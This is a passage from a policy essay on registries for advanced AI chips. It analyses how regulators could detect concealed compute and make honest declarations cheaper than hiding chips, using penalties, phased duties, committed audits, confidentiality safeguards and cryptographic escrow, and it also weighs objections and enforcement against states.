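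Small size is the most obvious reason that different checks would miss the same site. A small site has less cooling equipment, uses less electricity, needs fewer permits and employs fewer people. A regulator choosing a third check should therefore prefer one that doesn't depend on size, such as matching old sales records, even if another satellite survey would be cheaper.

False alarms also add up. If each of three checks wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent owners, and the errors are independent, at least one check will flag about 14 percent of them. A single flag should lead to a question to the owner, and two unrelated flags might justify a visit.

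### When a government hides the chips

A private owner has little control over the evidence that others hold about it. The electricity company, the landlord, the bank and the planning office keep their own records, and a court can order them to hand those records over. A government that hides its own chips may control all of these institutions.

| Evidence | Private owner at home | Foreign government hiding its own chips |
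|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Officials can follow up with a visit | A visit needs that government's consent |
| Electricity records | The regulator can ask the utility | The state may control the utility or use its own generators |
| Permits and company documents | Local officials usually have copies | The state can classify them |
| Bank and tax records | The regulator can seek legal access | Payments may stay inside the government |
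| Whistleblowers | The law can offer protection and rewards | Informants may face prison |
| Intelligence agencies | Domestic law usually limits their role | They may be the main source |

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. The need for power would not necessarily prevent this. The United States, for example, has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

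Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, break into computer networks and intercept communications. Intercepted traffic may reveal less than expected, because most of the data in a training run moves between chips and never leaves the site. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals can help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for searching a whole country. An agency that finds a site may be unable to show other governments its evidence without exposing its source.

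Sometimes the evidence comes from the hardware itself. Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million processors from TSMC, according to IAPS. Neither TSMC nor the US government noticed at the time. TechInsights, an independent research firm, took apart a Huawei AI chip and recognized TSMC's manufacturing, but by then TSMC had already shipped millions of the processors.

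## Making honest reporting the cheaper choice

Searching for hidden chips is slow, and some searches will fail. A government can also give owners less reason to hide chips. In the first example of the owner's calculation, honesty cost $20 million (C). Lying cost $12 million on average, based on a 20 percent chance of detection (p), a $50 million penalty (F) and a $2 million concealment cost (k). The designer of a registry can change C, p, F and k.

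| Change | Cost of honesty | Average cost of lying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $12 million | Lying |
| Detection probability rises from 20% to 60% | $20 million | $32 million | Honesty |
| Crossing the threshold costs $5 million | $5 million | $12 million | Honesty |
| Penalty rises from $50 million to $100 million | $20 million | $22 million | Honesty |
| Concealment cost rises from $2 million to $5 million | $20 million | $15 million | Lying |
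| C = $15 million, p = 30%, F = $60 million, k = $3 million | $15 million | $21 million | Honesty |

Tripling the detection probability raises the cost of lying the most, but it may not be possible for chips that an owner bought second-hand and keeps in an ordinary warehouse. Lowering the cost of crossing the threshold requires no extra detection. If crossing costs $5 million, honest reporting is cheaper than lying at any detection probability above 6 percent.

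### Phasing in the duties

A government could lower the cost of crossing a size threshold by adding duties in stages as owners acquire more hardware. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, an owner might only have to accept inspections and file a security plan, at a cost of $5 million. Heavier duties would start at larger sizes.

Each new step also gives owners just above it a reason to under-report. At the rates assumed earlier, every 1,000 hidden chips cost an owner $6 million on average, so an owner would hide up to about 3,300 chips to avoid a $20 million step and about 830 to avoid a $5 million one. Four $5 million steps therefore give owners a reason to lie across about the same total range of sizes as one $20 million step. The smaller steps are still better, because few owners are big enough to reach the upper ones and each lie leaves out fewer chips.

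A sliding scale avoids the steps. If the duties cost $2,000 for each chip above 10,000, up to $20 million, an owner of 12,000 would pay $4 million. Hiding a chip would save $2,000 and cost $6,000 on average, so no owner would gain by it. Fees, inspection hours and security spending can all grow with size, but a license requirement can't, because an owner either needs a license or doesn't. A sliding scale may also defeat the purpose of the rules if the danger begins at 10,000 chips, since the duties would be light at that size.

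Phasing by date works less well, because an owner that would pay $5 million this year and $20 million next year will take both amounts into account.

The government can also cut the cost of delay. At the rental price given earlier, 12,000 idle chips cost about $17 million a month. The government could remove most of that cost by letting owners keep using their chips while officials consider an application, at least where the rules aren't meant to stop the chips from running.

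### A reporting threshold far below the regulatory one

With a reporting threshold of 10,000, the hypothetical owner could stay silent and, if someone later counted its hardware, say that it had miscounted or hadn't known about the registry. If the threshold were 1,000, the owner would have to sign a list of 9,999 serial numbers and state that the list is complete.

Filing a false declaration is much riskier than filing nothing, because prosecutors can use the document as evidence and the employees who prepared it know what they left out. The regulator can also compare filings over time. It would have an obvious reason to visit an owner whose declared chips rose steadily from 4,000 to 9,999 and then stopped, while its customers and power use kept growing. But French companies gave false headcounts on a mandatory form, so a duty to file probably deters few owners from lying if nobody checks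 the answers.

Rented hardware needs a similar margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS reporting requirements* (2024), a comment on the proposed American rule, recommended also asking cloud companies about customers below the reporting threshold, because some of those customers may be trying to get around the threshold.

The drawback is that more small owners would have to file. The bureau expected its rule, which had a threshold of roughly 100,000 H100s, to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each. If 300 owners each spent that long, they would need 100,000 hours a year, the work of about 55 full-time staff. If 250 of them had fewer than 5,000 chips and could file simple totals in 40 hours each, the total would fall to about 27,000 hours, but the regulator would not get the serial numbers of those owners'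 chips.

### Penalties

Under a flat penalty, an owner that has decided to lie has no reason to hide fewer chips. A penalty of $25,000 per hidden chip would instead total about $50 million for the hypothetical owner and $1.25 billion for one that hid 50,000 chips. If the chance of detection were 20 percent, deterring the hypothetical owner would require a penalty of about $45,000 per hidden chip, nearly one and a half times the price of a chip.

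Scaled penalties do little to deter owners just above the line. An owner of 10,500 chips that hid 501 of them would have, at the earlier rates, a 5 percent chance of paying a $12.5 million penalty. Lying would cost it $1.1 million on average and save it $20 million. A minimum fine would help, but it would have to be about $390 million to deter this owner by itself. Under the sliding scale, the $12.5 million penalty would be just enough, because honesty would cost the owner only $1 million.

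Fines are also limited by what an owner can pay. A young cloud company with large debts might go bankrupt, so its managers may not care whether the fine is $90 million or $900 million. This is a good reason to make a named executive sign the declaration and to punish that person for a deliberate falsehood. The executive should not be liable for honest miscounts, or companies will struggle to find a sensible person willing to sign.

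Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, model a company that can collude with its auditor. They find a justification for penalizing chief executives. They also find that auditing can be useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud, if the company can easily compromise the auditor's independence. A regulator should therefore be cautious about accepting a certificate from an auditor that the owner chose and paid.

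### Correcting a false declaration

An owner that has already lied needs a reason to correct its declaration. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines how a government should treat offenders who report themselves. An offender with a 20 percent chance of paying $50 million faces an average penalty of $10 million. If the government charges $10 million or slightly less for a voluntary report, the offender will come forward. The offense still costs about the same, so it is no more attractive, and the government spends nothing looking for people who have reported.

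These offenders have finished the harmful act by the time they report it, but a chip owner that corrects its declaration must start following the stricter rules. Leniency therefore can't make up for weak detection when the rules are expensive. In the first example, continuing to lie costs $12 million on average and the rules cost $20 million, so the owner would keep quiet even if the correction were free. At a 60 percent detection probability, lying costs $32 million on average, and the owner would pay up to $12 million to correct the record.

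The charge for correcting a deliberate lie also shouldn't be zero. Otherwise an owner could file a low figure and correct it only if officials took an interest. A sensible charge would recover at least what the owner saved by avoiding the rules, and the reduced rate would end once the regulator opened an inquiry.

Honest mistakes should be treated more leniently. The draft in the Federal Register gave companies 14 days to resubmit an incomplete filing. A chip registry could let owners correct their own errors free of charge for 30 days after each filing.

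When an executive breaks the rules, the best approach may be to reduce the company's penalty if it reports the offence, but not the executive's. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* describes a model in which a board can investigate a manager's crime and receive a smaller corporate penalty by reporting it. In the model, reductions within a certain range both encourage the company to report and deter the manager.

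An amnesty makes most sense when the registry opens, because a false first declaration makes every later total wrong. The government could waive penalties for past reporting failures if an owner declares everything by a deadline, and announce that it will start comparing declarations with sellers' records the day after that deadline. It should offer this only once, since owners who expect a second amnesty will wait for it. It is hard to decide whether the amnesty should cover smuggled or stolen chips, because covering them would reward the crime but excluding them would keep their holders in hiding.

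Governments can also pay owners to report honestly. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, which would give owners a reason to hand the chips over. Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for truthful reports might improve on their scheme, but they leave rewards out because they are contrary to actual practice.

### Making undeclared chips less useful

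A government can raise k by making registration a condition of services that owners need anyway. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for trained models. The main enforcement tool would be a requirement that third parties use only registered models, and fines set as a percentage of turnover would be secondary.

A manufacturer could look up a chip's serial number in the registry before honoring its warranty or providing software support. An insurer could do the same before covering a server hall, and a grid operator before connecting one. If these services were worth 5 percent of a chip's price each year, losing them would cost the hypothetical owner of 2,001 undeclared chips about $3 million a year. That alone wouldn't deter the owner, but each request for service would also be a chance to discover an unregistered chip.

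These conditions would affect new hardware most, because old chips may be out of warranty and a warehouse may already have all the power it needs. Security updates should be exempt, because unpatched servers are easier to break into and a breach could harm people who had no part in the false declaration.

### Committing to audits

If every owner declares honestly because it expects an inspection, the inspectors will find nothing. A budget office that sees 11 inspectors and no violations may well move them to other work. The chance of detection then falls, and once owners notice, lying becomes worthwhile again.

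*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) analyzes a version of this problem in which the party that designs a contract can't bind itself to audit. The contract then has to give that party a reason to audit and the other party a reason to comply. The designer must trade efficiency against noncompliance. It also audits more often than it would if it could commit in advance, so keeping the option to skip audits doesn't necessarily save money.

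In *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, Jaag (2026) also makes truthful reporting depend on random audits that the regulator has legally committed to carry out. A registry law could create this commitment by setting a minimum number of random inspections a year and paying for them from registration fees. The regulator would publish how many it carried out, without naming the owners.

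Delegating audits can also encourage honest reporting. Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* considers a government that can make binding promises only about the totals of its tax audit policy. Such a government can do as well as one that can make binding promises about every detail if it hands the audits to a manager and rewards that manager according to the published totals. For chips, this suggests a separate inspectorate whose head is judged on the number of audits completed rather than the number of violations found.

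Outsiders could also check that the selection was random. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how a state could use public random numbers to choose which missile silos to open to show they are empty. A chip regulator could number its sites in a sealed list, pick numbers in a public draw, and show the list to an independent reviewer after the visits. Owners would not learn their numbers in advance.

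The government can audit some owners more than others. In the version of Kaplow and Shavell's model with several offenses, people who admit to more serious acts face fewer examinations because they have less left to hide. An owner that declares 12,000 chips has already accepted the stricter rules, so checks for underreporting should concentrate on owners that declare somewhat less than 10,000. Those checks should include purchase records as well as visits.

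### Keeping declarations confidential

An honest declaration by the owner of 12,000 chips reveals where about $372 million of hardware is, who its main customers are, and what the owner plans to do over the next six months. A rival could use this to bid for the same customers or power supply, and a foreign spy could use it to choose a target. Sastry and colleagues point out that cloud companies publish little about the location and capacity of their large data centers, and that even an official who leaves the regulator for a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them.

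These fears raise the cost of registering honestly. An owner that sees a 5 percent chance of a leak costing it $40 million will treat registration as $2 million more expensive. Security that removed this risk would have the same effect on its decision as cutting the cost of compliance by $2 million.

The 2024 draft required companies to send notifications by email, which gave them some reason to worry. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024), from a trade association for software and information companies, warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately fails if an intruder gets into the inbox. It asked for isolated storage with strict access controls. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from another technology trade group, asked the bureau to collect only the data it needed and to exempt the reports explicitly from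 the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for the same exemption.

The draft promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publishing the information unless the President decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

MIRI agreed that the information was extremely sensitive, but argued that this did not justify weak reporting. It proposed three levels of secrecy. In a chip registry, the top level could hold addresses and serial numbers, the middle level each owner's total, and the lowest level public national figures.

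The regulator can also divide the data among its staff. One team could check serial numbers against sellers' records, using codes in place of owners' names. A second team could hold the list matching codes to names, and inspectors could receive an address only just before visiting it. A thief or corrupt official who got into one part of the system would then learn much less.

Owners fear leaks, but they also fear how the government might later use the data. A law can list the permitted uses and punish officials who go beyond them. If the list doesn't include setting a cap on chips, the government would need a new law to use the register for that, which would at least give owners a warning and a public debate. Sastry and colleagues also suggest limits on what regulators may ask for, court review, internal inspectors and public reports.

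### Fixing a declaration now and revealing it later

Cryptography lets an owner file a declaration that the government can't read yet. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, such as 256 bits. Changing a single digit in the document changes the string, and it is practically impossible to work out the document from the string or to find another document that produces the same one. An owner could file the string today and the document next year, and the government could check that the document had not changed.

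Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a version that reveals one site at a time. With four sites, it works like this:

1. The owner writes an entry for each site, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and hashes each entry.
2. It combines the hashes for sites 1 and 2 and hashes the result. It does the same for sites 3 and 4.
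3. It combines and hashes those two results to get a single top hash, which it files.
4. To reveal site 4, it hands over that entry, the hash for site 3 and the combined hash for sites 1 and 2. The inspector recalculates the top hash and compares it with the one on file.

The inspector learns nothing about the other three sites, and the owner can't alter any of them without changing the top hash.

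Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full list of the country's nuclear sites, but for North Korea such a list could serve as a map of targets if the talks collapsed. The scheme divides the country into a grid of 151,200 points about a mile apart. Each point has an entry that records either a site or nothing, although they expected only 100 to 200 real sites. If American officials suspected an undeclared site, they could name its coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. An inspection could wait if the entry recorded the site, but an empty entry would lead to a special inspection.

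Rival governments could declare AI data centers in the same way. The scheme would also work for serial numbers. If inspectors found one of the 2,001 chips in the Dayton warehouse, the owner could not prove that its filed declaration included that chip, and could no longer add it.

The method guarantees only that a declaration hasn't changed, so it doesn't stop an owner from committing to a false figure. Until the owner reveals the entries, the regulator also can't compare them with sellers' records or tell whether a threshold applies. A national registry should therefore require owners to declare totals and serial numbers openly, and use this method, if at all, for details such as site layouts. The method seems more valuable between states that would otherwise declare nothing. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) traces the idea to a 1990 proposal by the physicist Richard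 Garwin for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, and treats its own system as a complement to other forms of verification.

### Objections to having a registry

Some people object to the registry itself, however well it works, partly because they worry about surveillance. A person's use of computers can reveal almost anything about them. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse a register of chips, and their main answer is to leave out consumer hardware. They estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A register of large holdings also doesn't record what anyone computes. This answer is convincing at a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, but would be less so if a government lowered the threshold or began to collect customers' workloads.

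The burden on owners drew the most complaints in 2024. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all said that the estimate of 333 hours a year was too low and asked for less frequent reports. SIIA was particularly concerned about start-ups. MIRI thought quarterly reports were about right and wanted companies to report major unplanned developments without waiting for the next report, for example within a week.

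Much of the expected work had little to do with hardware. The Chamber listed teams that test models and forecast customers' needs, as well as those that run the computers. Declaring only chips should take less time, particularly if owners can confirm in one line that nothing has changed. The bureau said it would allow this, but CCIA found the draft unclear about clusters that a company had already reported.

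The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) made a different criticism, calling computing power a poor measure of a model's risk and warning that open-source projects often have no clear owner to file a report. Both objections are stronger against a register of models than a register of chips, because every chip has an owner and can be counted without judging how dangerous it is. But if computing power is a poor measure of risk, the stricter rules that begin at 10,000 chips need another justification.

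Owners who see a registry as the first step toward caps or confiscation have evidence for that view. Convergence Analysis predicts that registration would make later limits easier, and Scher and colleagues describe mandatory reporting as a foundation for gathering chips into monitored facilities. Sastry and colleagues discuss annual production limits and a government reserve that would buy most new AI chips, though at market prices, and they set out serious drawbacks of both. Legal safeguards can slow a move from registration to caps or confiscation, but they can't rule it out. Someone who thinks any cap would be a mistake therefore has a reasonable ground for opposing the registry too.

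Few owners would move $372 million of hardware abroad to save $20 million, but more might build their next data center there. The 2024 draft covered the foreign branches of American companies, but its definition didn't mention subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Counting all companies under the same controller would close that gap for American owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies track advanced chips through a shared registry, which would leave non-American owners fewer attractive places to go.

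The hardest objection to answer is that honest companies will bear the burden of complying while dishonest ones hide their hardware, as happens in the first example. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) offers a partial reply. A developer that splits a training run among scattered sites loses efficiency and needs more chips, so it has more hardware to keep off the register. If many registered chips stopped reporting their locations at once, officials would notice, and getting enough unregistered ones would take large-scale smuggling or manufacturing.

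The reply holds only if the registry already covers most chips, which it may not do in its first years. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked that chipmakers report large purchases and buyers report resales, with location checks built into the chips to follow. Without measures like these, the objection is right, because a registry that relied on declarations alone would put honest owners at a disadvantage.

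### When the owner is a state

Fines require a court that can make the offender pay, and no court can easily do that to a government that hides its own chips. Even a large fine might seem small compared with a military advantage. A state that valued a secret cluster at $10 billion and saw a 20 percent chance of exposure would be deterred only if exposure cost it more than $50 billion.

The loss would therefore have to be something the state can't easily replace, such as its supply of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agreement whose members would not use their best chips for excessively risky training and would restrict non-members' access to those chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using registry data to deny violators export licenses and coordinate trade restrictions against them, with regional groups of countries applying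 the same penalties.

This threat is strongest against countries that import their chips. China increasingly makes its own, and Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting a country off encourages it to build a separate supply chain, which would leave other governments with less influence and fewer records. A country that makes its own chips may have more to lose if a rival stops limiting its AI projects. If each government limits its own projects only while the other does, hiding a cluster puts that agreement at risk.

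Either response also hurts the government that carries it out, because its chipmakers lose a customer or it restarts a race it wanted to avoid. A state considering cheating may therefore doubt that anyone will act. The parties could reduce that doubt by agreeing beforehand which findings would trigger an inspection, how soon the accused government must allow it, and which exports would stop if it refused.
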